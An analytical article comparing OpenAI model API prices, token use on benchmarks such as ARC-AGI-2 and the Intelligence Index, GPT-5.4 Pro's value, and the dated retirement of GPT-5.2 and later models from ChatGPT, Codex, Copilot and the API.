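| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.0044 |
| 21 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional | $4 | $20 | $0.0800 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $0.2000 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.0400 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0020 |
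| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.1600 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.0400 |

Prices first rose with GPT-5.2, whose launch rates appear in TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2* (2025). Input and output rates both went up 40% from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 raised the price of most requests by a smaller percentage, and only requests with a great deal of input and very little output went up by slightly more than 40%.

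GPT-5.5 reached the API on 24 April, a day after it was announced, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). It cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, as The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5* pointed out. But GPT-5.5 Pro stayed at GPT-5.4 Pro's prices of $30 and $180, so it cost six times as much as the ordinary model, down from 12 times in the GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 generations.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began selling its main line in three sizes: Sol, Terra and Luna. Terra, the middle size, launched at the same price as GPT-5.4. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the launch rates beside the reduced ones. Sol's lower price was a promotion that OpenAI first guaranteed until 21 November and then extended to 30 November.

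OpenAI attributed the July cuts to efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20%, and its experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. These gains could explain the 20% cut to Terra, but they are much smaller than the 80% cut to Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to competition from Anthropic and from cheaper Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Luna's launch price probably included a wide profit margin that OpenAI later gave up, although the company also credited years of earlier improvements.

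Whether prices have risen or fallen since GPT-5.4 depends on which newer model replaces it. A developer who wants OpenAI's most capable model now pays 16 cents for the example request on GPT-6.2 Astra, almost three times the GPT-5.4 price. The same request costs 4 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, the model for everyday work, which is 27% less than on GPT-5.4. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI set Sol's rates of $2 and $10 in September, when it halved the price of the previous Sol. OpenAI kept those rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol.

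The latest price page, OpenAI's *Flagship models* from November, does not list GPT-5.4. It covers only the newest models, so the omission is not evidence that OpenAI has stopped selling GPT-5.4.

The November page is also easy to misread because it has separate tables for different speeds of service. A million input tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4 in Batch, $8 at the standard rate and $16 in Fast mode. Ultrafast, which is faster still, costs $24 until the end of February 2027 and $48 after that. The standard rate is a little more than three times GPT-5.4's $2.50, but someone who used the Ultrafast rate for the comparison would think input had become roughly ten or twenty times as expensive.

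GPT-5.4 has no charge for storing input in the cache, but since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has charged 1.25 times the input rate for this. On GPT-6.2 Astra, storing a million tokens costs $10 for 30 minutes or $20 for 12 hours, and reading them back costs $0.40, a twentieth of the input rate. The change benefits programs that use the same instructions hundreds of times an hour, but storing a prompt and never reusing it costs more than not caching it.

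### Rivals' prices

When GPT-5.4 came out, its main competitors were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 for input and $25 for output, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $2 and $12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. The example request would have cost 10 cents on Claude Opus 4.6, 5.5 cents on GPT-5.4 and 4.4 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These comparisons are rougher than those between OpenAI's own models because each company divides text into tokens differently. A report that takes 10,000 tokens in GPT-5.4 may take noticeably more or fewer in Claude or Gemini.

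By September the price of OpenAI's most expensive ordinary model had risen to match Anthropic's. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released a few days earlier. Forkast argues that OpenAI matched the price deliberately. The timing is consistent with that, but OpenAI could also have chosen round numbers independently.

### Tokens per task

The cost of a job depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as on the published rates. For example, OpenAI set the standard input and output rates for GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below those for GPT-6 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, the new model scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

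A developer could have saved more than two thirds, but the 20% price cut would have saved only a fifth if the model had used the same tokens as before. Cheaper caching could explain some of the rest, because OpenAI cut the price of reading cached input by 60%. But even a bill made up entirely of cached input would have fallen by only 60%. Assuming that OpenAI calculated both costs at standard rates, the new model must also have used fewer tokens, which matches OpenAI's description of it.

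## Tests of what GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro deliver for their price

OpenAI also defended GPT-5.4's higher rates by saying that the model uses fewer tokens per task. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, calls the model the company's "most token efficient reasoning model yet". Independent testers found that GPT-5.4 cost a fifth less to run than GPT-5.2 on one set of puzzles but over a quarter more on a broad collection of tests.

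### The 47% saving in the launch post

The launch post gives a token saving for only one experiment, which is about tools. Developers can connect a model to outside services, such as a calendar or a database, through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model needs a description of each tool it might use. Previously, developers' software put all the descriptions in the prompt. With a feature called tool search, GPT-5.4 instead gets a short list of tools and looks up a full description only when it needs that tool.

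OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a tool-use benchmark from the company Scale, with 36 MCP servers connected. Using tool search instead of putting every tool description in the prompt cut total tokens by 47%, with the same accuracy.

Both set-ups used GPT-5.4, so the experiment measures the benefit of tool search, not the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. A developer whose application has only three tools would save very little.

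The bill would probably fall by less than 47%, because repeated tool descriptions are mostly cached input, which is billed at a lower rate. Suppose an agent makes ten requests, each with 20,000 tokens of descriptions. Those 200,000 tokens would cost 50 cents at GPT-5.4's full input rate, but only 9.5 cents if the last nine requests read the descriptions from the cache.

The launch post also quotes a customer whose agents work on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association websites. The customer reported that GPT-5.4 used about 70% fewer tokens and succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, up from 73–79% with earlier computer-use models. The customer didn't name those models, so this isn't good evidence of a saving over GPT-5.2.

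### What GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 cost to test

Two organisations measured the cost of running both models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, measures the cost per task on its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Test | GPT-5.2 generation | GPT-5.4 generation | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, full run | $2,304 | $2,951 | +28% |
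| ARC-AGI-2, ordinary model, per task | $1.90 | $1.52 | −20% |
| ARC-AGI-2, Pro model, per task | $15.72 | $16.41 | +4% |

The index costs come from *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives almost the same cost for GPT-5.4 at `xhigh` effort, with a score of 57 points. The article concludes that the price increase "largely negated" the gain in efficiency. On this index, the increase more than cancelled any saving, since the total cost rose.

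The Batch attributes the 57 points to GPT-5.4 Pro. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the cost matches the ordinary model's and Artificial Analysis lists no index score for GPT-5.4 Pro.

GPT-5.3-Codex, which has the same rates as GPT-5.2, scored 54 points for $1,650. GPT-5.4 scored three points more and cost 79% more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.2 for $892. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting is less certain, because Mowshowitz gives its cost as $4,970 and The Batch gives it as $2,486, almost exactly half.

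Higher prices alone could explain GPT-5.4's 28% higher bill if input made up about 59% of GPT-5.2's bill, because OpenAI raised the input rate much more than the output rate. If input made up a smaller share, GPT-5.4 must have used more tokens, assuming that input and output changed by the same proportion.

ARC-AGI-2 supports OpenAI's claim much better. In each puzzle, the model must work out a visual rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. GPT-5.2 at `xhigh` effort solved 52.9% at $1.90 per task, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an earlier article in The Batch. Usman Salis, citing ARC Prize, reports 74.0% at $1.52 per task for GPT-5.4. Salis doesn't give the effort setting, but OpenAI's own result of 73.3% was at `xhigh`, so the comparison is probably fair.

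GPT-5.4 cost 20% less than GPT-5.2 despite its higher rates, so it must have used fewer tokens. It used about 25% fewer if the bill was all output and 44% fewer if it was all input. Including failed attempts, each solved puzzle cost $2.05 with GPT-5.4, down from $3.59 with GPT-5.2.

The type of task may explain why the two tests disagree. Puzzles have short prompts and need a lot of reasoning, so most of the cost is for output, whose price OpenAI raised by only 7%. The Intelligence Index includes agent tasks, which use more input. Neither organisation has confirmed this explanation.

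Artificial Analysis assumes that a typical agent workload uses seven cached input tokens and two uncached ones for every output token. With that mix, a million tokens cost $1.87 on GPT-5.2 and $2.17 on GPT-5.4, according to its pages for the two models. GPT-5.4 would need to use about 14% fewer tokens of each kind to cost the same as GPT-5.2.

List prices are often a poor guide to the cost of reasoning models. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons. On single questions, the main reason was the number of reasoning tokens the models used.

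Moon's own experiment shows that costs can vary even for one model. Moon sent 30 competition mathematics problems to Anthropic's Sonnet 5, five times each, with effort explicitly set to high, then repeated the test with the setting left out, which Anthropic's documentation describes as equivalent. The explicit setting cost 15% more per call on average, with no detectable difference in accuracy. A difference of 20% or 28% between two models on one test could therefore change considerably in another run.

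GPT-5.2 was also hard to improve on. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were accurate and cheap on coding tasks, partly because they opened and edited fewer files. GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.2, but this doesn't show how much of the reduction came with GPT-5.4.

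### How reasoning effort and software change the bill

Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.4 took about 162 seconds to begin answering at `xhigh` reasoning effort, about three seconds at `low`, and about two without reasoning. Mowshowitz's review lists the model's speed as 74 tokens per second. At that speed, 160 seconds of reasoning would produce roughly 12,000 tokens and cost 18 cents.

At `none`, the default in the API, there are no reasoning tokens to save, so GPT-5.4 can offset its higher rates only by giving shorter answers or using less input. But it scores better than GPT-5.2 at this setting. On simulated customer-service tasks for a telephone company, OpenAI reports 64.3% for GPT-5.4 and 57.2% for GPT-5.2. The average error in reading documents was also lower, at 0.109 for GPT-5.4 and 0.140 for GPT-5.2, where zero is perfect.

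Moon compared low and high effort on GPT-5.4 mini using five mathematics problems. The model solved four of the five at both settings, and the average call cost one cent at low effort and four cents at high effort. Five problems are far too few to show that high effort doesn't help, but a developer could run the same comparison on a sample of their own work before choosing a setting.

The software around a model also affects what it delivers for its price. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at medium effort on 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent completes jobs through a computer's command line. With the paper's own agent software, SPELL, the model solved 36 tasks for $25.72, or about 32 cents per attempt and 71 cents per solved task. With the same model, Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, kept much more text in the context on average.

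A typical SPELL task used 20,000 uncached input tokens, 49,000 cached ones and 17,000 output tokens. Output was a fifth of the tokens but about 80% of the cost. With the same input, GPT-5.4 would cost the same as GPT-5.2 if it produced 14% fewer output tokens.

GPT-5.4 can still use a lot of tokens. Aigazine reports that it averaged about 72,000 tokens per run on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. GPT-5.4's typical solution was 968 lines long, compared with 169 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models cost about the same to run.

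### What GPT-5.4 Pro adds

At launch, GPT-5.4 Pro scored clearly higher than GPT-5.4 on hard reasoning and web research, but slightly lower on two tests of office work. The table also includes GPT-5.2 Pro, the older model at a similar price. All the scores come from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves extremely hard mathematics problems | 31.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
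| ARC-AGI-2 | Works out rules in unfamiliar visual puzzles | 54.2% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure information on the web | 77.9% | 82.7% | 89.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answers expert-level academic questions | 50.0% | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | Researches financial questions | Not reported | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers advanced science questions | 93.2% | 92.8% | 94.4% |
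| GDPval | Produces professional work, which graders compare with an expert's | 74.1% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Investment-bank modelling | Builds spreadsheets like a junior analyst's | 71.7% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

These are launch results from March 2026. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average on *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

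OpenAI ran the tests in a research environment and warned that ChatGPT might give slightly different output. Scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 are also harder to compare because conditions differed on some tests. On GDPval, OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a slightly lower effort setting than GPT-5.4. On BrowseComp, it tested GPT-5.4 later, with an updated list of blocked websites, so changes to the web and to OpenAI's search system also affected the scores.

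For someone already paying for GPT-5.2 Pro, the ordinary GPT-5.4 may be the best value in the table. It costs roughly a tenth as much per token and scores higher on five of the seven tests with results for both models, the exceptions being FrontierMath Tier 4 and GPQA Diamond. Matt Shumer, who tested GPT-5.4 for a week before its release, says in comments that Mowshowitz quotes that he relied on Pro models for almost everything before GPT-5.4 and barely used them afterwards.

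The improvement over GPT-5.2 is less consistent. GPT-5.4's score rose from 70.9% to 83.0% on GDPval and by only 0.4 points on GPQA Diamond, but fell from 59.5% to 56.0% on FinanceAgent. A user whose work resembles the last two tests would have had little reason to pay more for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI gave no margins of error for GDPval, so the one-point difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro may be chance. The 3.7-point difference on investment-bank modelling is harder to dismiss, although outsiders can't check that test because it is internal to OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on FinanceAgent, so it isn't necessarily worse at financial work in general. The results suggest that more computation doesn't reliably improve a spreadsheet or a report when the instructions are already clear.

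The gain on FrontierMath Tier 4 is measured on only 48 problems, of which GPT-5.4 solved 13 and GPT-5.4 Pro 18. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of those problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of these 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI keeps private. The difference isn't statistically significant, and one would expect the reverse if access had inflated the score. On one problem, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

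### When a 12-fold rate could pay

Epoch AI also ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4 at `xhigh`. GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems in at least one of the ten runs, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run. Epoch AI didn't publish the costs. If each run used as many tokens as the GPT-5.4 Pro run, the ten runs together would cost 83% as much as that run, because GPT-5.4's price per token is a twelfth of GPT-5.4 Pro's.

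This only helps if the user can recognise the correct answer among ten attempts. A programmer can test each version of a program, and a mathematician may be able to check a proof. Someone who asks for a judgement on a legal dispute would have no easy way to choose between ten opinions, so one better answer could be worth more.

GPT-5.4 Pro's advantage in finding new results can also be temporary. It was the first model to solve one of Epoch AI's unsolved mathematics problems. According to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, GPT-5.4 at `xhigh` and two rival models later solved the same problem using a general scaffold, software that organises a model's attempts.

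ARC-AGI-2 gives the clearest figures for deciding whether GPT-5.4 Pro is worth its price. In the results that Salis reports, GPT-5.4 Pro cost $14.89 more per task than GPT-5.4 and solved 9.3 percentage points more of the puzzles, which works out to about $160 for each additional puzzle solved. At those success rates, paying for GPT-5.4 Pro on every task is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than about $160 to the user, including the loss avoided by not acting on a wrong one.

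If the user can easily check answers, it makes more sense to try GPT-5.4 first and send only the failures to GPT-5.4 Pro. With 26% of the puzzles going to GPT-5.4 Pro, the average cost per puzzle would be about $5.79, compared with $16.41 for using GPT-5.4 Pro every time. This assumes that GPT-5.4 Pro uses no more tokens than average on the puzzles GPT-5.4 fails, which is probably optimistic because those puzzles are likely to be harder.

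GPT-5.4 Pro cost 10.8 times as much as GPT-5.4 on these puzzles, slightly less than the 12-fold difference in rates. The gap is wider for agents because GPT-5.4 Pro has no cached rate. On Artificial Analysis's agent mix, a million tokens cost $45 with GPT-5.4 Pro, about 21 times as much as with GPT-5.4.

SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same rates as GPT-5.4 Pro, as a model for scientific research and long reasoning tasks rather than everyday agent work. GPT-5.4 Pro's launch scores suggest a similar use. Pro plan subscribers pay no extra charge per message, so waiting time and usage limits matter more to them than these costs.

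### Accuracy above the long-prompt threshold

OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts starts at 272,000 input tokens, close to the point where GPT-5.4's recall gets much worse. The main evidence is MRCR v2, which tests whether the model can find the right passage among eight similar ones. The table shows OpenAI's scores and the cost of a prompt in each range, assuming uncached input and a 2,000-token answer.

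| Example prompt | MRCR v2 range | Score | Cost of request | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | $0.53 | $0.67 |
| 400,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | $2.05 | $3.56 |
| 800,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | $4.05 | $11.05 |

The last column shows the average cost of a correct answer, assuming the score is the chance of getting one. A prompt four times as long costs about 16 times as much per correct answer. The surcharge accounts for part of the increase, and the fall in recall roughly doubles the cost again.

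GPT-5.4 does even worse when it has to connect information across a long text. In Graphwalks, the model has to trace links through a network of points in the prompt. On one version of the test, its score fell from 93.0% for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens to 21.4% for prompts between 256,000 and a million, and on another from 89.8% to 32.4%.

OpenAI reported no GPT-5.2 scores above 256,000 tokens, so these results don't show whether GPT-5.4 is better than its predecessor at very long prompts. Below that length the two are nearly equal. In the longest range they share, GPT-5.4 scored 79.3% and GPT-5.2 77.0%, but GPT-5.2 did slightly better in two of the shorter ranges. Someone who mainly looks up passages in long documents would pay 43% more for input and get about the same recall.

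If the task allows it, splitting a long prompt can therefore improve recall and save money. Splitting an 800,000-token prompt into four parts of 200,000, with a 2,000-token answer for each, would cost $2.12 instead of $4.05, and each part would fall in the range where GPT-5.4 scored 79.3%.

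## How GPT-5.2 Thinking was withdrawn: the dated records

GPT-5.2 found passages in long documents about as well as GPT-5.4, so a subscriber who used it mainly for that had some reason to keep it. ChatGPT offered it until 12 June 2026, a week after the retirement date OpenAI had announced when it launched GPT-5.4.

The ChatGPT release notes are the best evidence of when GPT-5.2 Thinking was withdrawn, because OpenAI dates each entry. The company's help pages are weaker evidence because OpenAI rewrites them without marking the changes, and one of them gave a very different end date for subscribers.

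| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4, moves GPT-5.2 Thinking to Legacy Models and sets its retirement for 5 June |
| 23 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.5; a help page later promises GPT-5.2 Thinking for 90 days from this launch |
| 2 June | GPT-5.2 disappears from Codex for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account |
| 5 June | The announced retirement date passes without an entry in the release notes; GitHub removes GPT-5.2 from most of its Copilot assistant |
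| 10 June | OpenAI changes the model picker for Plus and Pro |
| 12 June | OpenAI retires GPT-5.2 Instant, Thinking and Pro from ChatGPT |
| 23 July | OpenAI shuts down `gpt-5.2-codex` in the API |
| 10 August | Scheduled API shutdown of `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` |

GPT-5.2 Thinking was ChatGPT's main reasoning model for 84 days, then remained available as a legacy model for 99 days after its replacement arrived.

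On 10 June, OpenAI changed how subscribers chose a reasoning level. Standard became Medium, Extended became High, and Heavy, which only Pro subscribers had, became Extra High. OpenAI dropped the Light setting. It did not mention legacy models in its entry on the change, so it is unclear whether the new menu made GPT-5.2 Thinking harder to find during its last two days.

After the retirement, existing GPT-5.2 conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model. A chat started with GPT-5.2 Thinking in February therefore skipped GPT-5.4, unless the user had switched models in the meantime. GPT-5.1 Thinking chats had skipped GPT-5.2 Thinking in the same way in March.

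OpenAI listed no exceptions for companies on 12 June. In February, it had let Business, Enterprise and Edu customers keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users build, for another seven weeks, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* is little help on GPT-5.2, because its early-June list omits that model but still includes GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

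### Three conflicting end dates

| End date for GPT-5.2 Thinking | Where OpenAI gave it | Days after GPT-5.4's release | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | GPT-5.4 launch post, 5 March | 92 | The original plan |
| 12 June | ChatGPT release notes, 12 June | 99 | The actual retirement |
| About 22 July | Help page on GPT-5.5 | 139 | Probably an editing mistake |

The release notes support 12 June as the removal date. OpenAI wrote that the models were no longer available "as of June 12, 2026". The phrase probably marks the day of removal rather than a date a few days after it, because OpenAI used the same wording on 26 June for GPT-4.5, which it had scheduled to retire that day, and on 11 March for GPT-5.1, whose retirement date its separate help page confirms.

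The July date comes from *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the help page where OpenAI told Plus and Pro users that GPT-5.2 Thinking would remain in Legacy Models for 90 days after GPT-5.5 Thinking launched. Ninety days from 23 April is 22 July. A copy of the page from 16 June, four days after OpenAI retired the model, still contained this promise.

Other parts of the help page were out of date too. It directed people who wanted canvas, ChatGPT's editing window for documents and code, to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although OpenAI had announced on 28 May that canvas would no longer work with that model. The page still described the Light, Standard, Extended and Heavy settings six days after OpenAI began replacing them.

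The promise would fit the other records if one model number in it were changed. If OpenAI meant 90 days after the launch of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking would have stayed until 3 June, two days before the date in the launch post. If it meant that GPT-5.4 Thinking would stay for 90 days after the launch of GPT-5.5, this was an ordinary promise about the next model due for retirement. OpenAI may have updated an old page for GPT-5.5 and changed one model name too many or too few. Still, a subscriber who relied on the page lost the model 40 days early.

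The one-week delay after 5 June is harder to explain. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 Thinking After GPT-5.3 Instant Update* reports that GPT-5.2 Instant was due to retire on 3 June, two days before GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI may have decided to remove all the GPT-5.2 models together, but it could have done that on 5 June. It may also have wanted the new model picker in place first. Both are guesses, since OpenAI did not acknowledge the missed date in its 12 June entry.

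The entry also describes the earlier notice incompletely. OpenAI wrote that it had announced the retirement with GPT-5.3 Instant, which came out on 3 March. It gave the retirement date for GPT-5.2 Thinking two days later, in the GPT-5.4 launch post. That post included no retirement date for GPT-5.2 Pro, although OpenAI retired it on the same day as the other two.

### The 90-day rule

In the 12 June entry, OpenAI also said that a model will "generally remain available" in ChatGPT for 90 days after OpenAI releases its successor. The table compares this rule with what happened to five generations of models.

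| Model | Successor and its release | 90 days later | Left ChatGPT | Days after successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant, 3 March 2026 | 1 June | 12 June | 101 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking and Pro | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 3 June | 12 June | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 22 July | No dated record for ordinary chat | Unknown |
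| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 7 October | 14 October | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 in ordinary chat, 7 October | 5 January 2027 | Planned for 23 December 2026 | 77 |

GPT-5.1 fits the rule to the day. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 stayed available one to two weeks past the 90 days, so a subscriber could have treated the rule as a minimum for these three generations. The start of the 90 days for GPT-5.5 is well established, because Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

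The retirement date for GPT-5.5 comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of announcements that OpenAI publishes separately from the ChatGPT notes. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ordinary chat, Codex and ChatGPT Work (its agent for longer tasks), but kept it in the API.

#### GPT-5.4

OpenAI's dated records do not show when GPT-5.4 Thinking left ordinary chat. The ChatGPT notes up to 30 October have no entry for its removal, and neither does Releasebot's copy. The model may still have been removed, because both records are incomplete. The ChatGPT notes also omit the retirement of GPT-5.5, and Releasebot's copy omits the retirement of GPT-5.2.

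The rule would have kept GPT-5.4 Thinking available until about 22 July. In mid-November, OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's models listed GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 as the choices in ordinary chat and did not mention GPT-5.4. OpenAI probably removed GPT-5.4 by 14 October, since keeping it after retiring the newer GPT-5.5 would have been odd.

The only firm withdrawal date for GPT-5.4 applies to Codex. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian version of its release notes, announced on 31 July that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini would leave Codex on 31 August for people who signed in with ChatGPT. That was 130 days after OpenAI announced GPT-5.5. OpenAI recommended replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Terra and the mini with GPT-5.6 Luna. Both older models remained in the API, and programmers could still use them in Codex by signing in with an API key.

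#### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chat on 23 December, 77 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 there. If OpenAI keeps to that date, GPT-5.6 Sol will be the first model in the table to be removed before its 90 days are over.

The 23 December date makes more sense if OpenAI counted from GPT-6 Sol's earlier release in ChatGPT Work and Codex on 22 September, 92 days before. Subscribers who use only ordinary chat will still have had less time than they would expect from the rule, because they could not choose GPT-6 Sol until October.

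Releasebot lists the notice under 23 November, 30 days before the planned removal on 23 December. GPT-5.6 Terra is due to leave Work and Codex on the same day, except for some organisations whose requests OpenAI processes in the United Arab Emirates. GPT-5.6 Luna will stay. OpenAI wrote that it was "targeting" 23 December, so the date could slip, as it did for GPT-5.2.

A few days before the notice, OpenAI had told users on its help page that releasing GPT-6 would not retire older models they could still select. That was narrowly correct, because the GPT-6 rollout did not itself remove GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone who read it as a promise of continued access would have been wrong within a week. Subscribers who relied on the July date for GPT-5.2 Thinking had been similarly mistaken.

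#### Older models

OpenAI applied the 90-day rule differently to models from before GPT-5. On 28 May it announced that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, would leave ChatGPT on 26 August, 90 days after the notice but more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI gave about 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 15 days' notice for GPT-4o.

GPT-5.2 Thinking got unusually long notice for a ChatGPT model. The launch post on 5 March gave subscribers three months to prepare, and the model was withdrawn 99 days later.

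### Codex and GitHub Copilot

Programmers who signed in to Codex with a ChatGPT account lost GPT-5.2 earlier than people who used it in ordinary chat. *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for people who run Codex from the command line, dates the removal to 2 June. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum also mentioned 2 June and reported that GPT-5.3-Codex went at the same time. Programmers could still use both models in Codex by signing in with an API key.

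OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from Codex on 2 June, 89 days after the release of GPT-5.4, which nearly matches the 90-day rule it stated ten days later. The launch post had promised GPT-5.2 Thinking until 5 June only in ChatGPT's model picker, so the Codex removal did not contradict it. A Plus subscriber who used GPT-5.2 in both places lost it in Codex three days before that date and in ChatGPT a week after it, on 12 June.

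GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, offers OpenAI's models in its assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) confirms that the company removed both models from Copilot's chat, inline editing, code completion and agent modes on 5 June. GPT-5.2 remained in Copilot's code review feature, which comments on proposed changes.

The removal date also changed. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026), dated 1 May, had set it for 1 June and had listed GPT-5.2-Codex, not GPT-5.2, as the model that would stay in code review. GitHub did not explain either change.

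GitHub decides which models Copilot offers, and its post contains no information about ChatGPT. Its confirmation is therefore not evidence that OpenAI kept its promise, even though the model and the date are the same. The companies also did not follow a common plan for replacements. GitHub recommended GPT-5.3-Codex to people who had used GPT-5.2-Codex three days after OpenAI had removed GPT-5.3-Codex from its own programming tool for ChatGPT subscribers.

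### How much notice API developers get

GPT-5.2 Thinking remained available in the API as `gpt-5.2` after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. OpenAI had not announced an API shutdown date for it by 3 August.

OpenAI gives API developers firmer guarantees than ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of API shutdowns, sets minimum notice periods for three kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Example |
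|---|---|---|
| Generally available model | 6 months | `gpt-5.2` |
| Specialised variant, such as one for chat, programming or research | 3 months | `gpt-5.2-codex` |
| Preview model | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | `computer-use-preview` |

The notice period begins when OpenAI announces the deprecation. OpenAI emails developers using the model and adds the shutdown date to its list. OpenAI can shorten the period for safety or legal reasons. Some customers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated computing capacity. They have to arrange this with OpenAI's sales team.

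A developer needs this time because a replacement model may answer differently. A company that uses GPT-5.2 to sort insurance claims, for example, would have to run old claims through the new model, compare the results and possibly rewrite its instructions before switching.

OpenAI's list of 3 August contains two versions of GPT-5.2:

| API name | Notice | Shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
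| `gpt-5.2-codex` | 22 April | 23 July | 92 days |
| `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` | 8 May | 10 August | 94 days |
| `gpt-5.2` | None by 3 August | None by 3 August | At least 6 months once announced |
| `gpt-5.2-pro` | None by 3 August | None by 3 August | At least 6 months once announced |

The programming model's shutdown exceeded the three-month minimum by one day, and the chat model's exceeded it by two. The `chat-latest` name refers to the Instant model, so the August shutdown did not affect developers who used GPT-5.2 for reasoning.

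That distinction confused at least one ChatGPT user, who had taken the 10 August date as a sign that the model would stay until then, according to another forum thread, *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*. Vaughan, citing OpenAI's list, also gives 10 August as the shutdown date for plain `gpt-5.2`.

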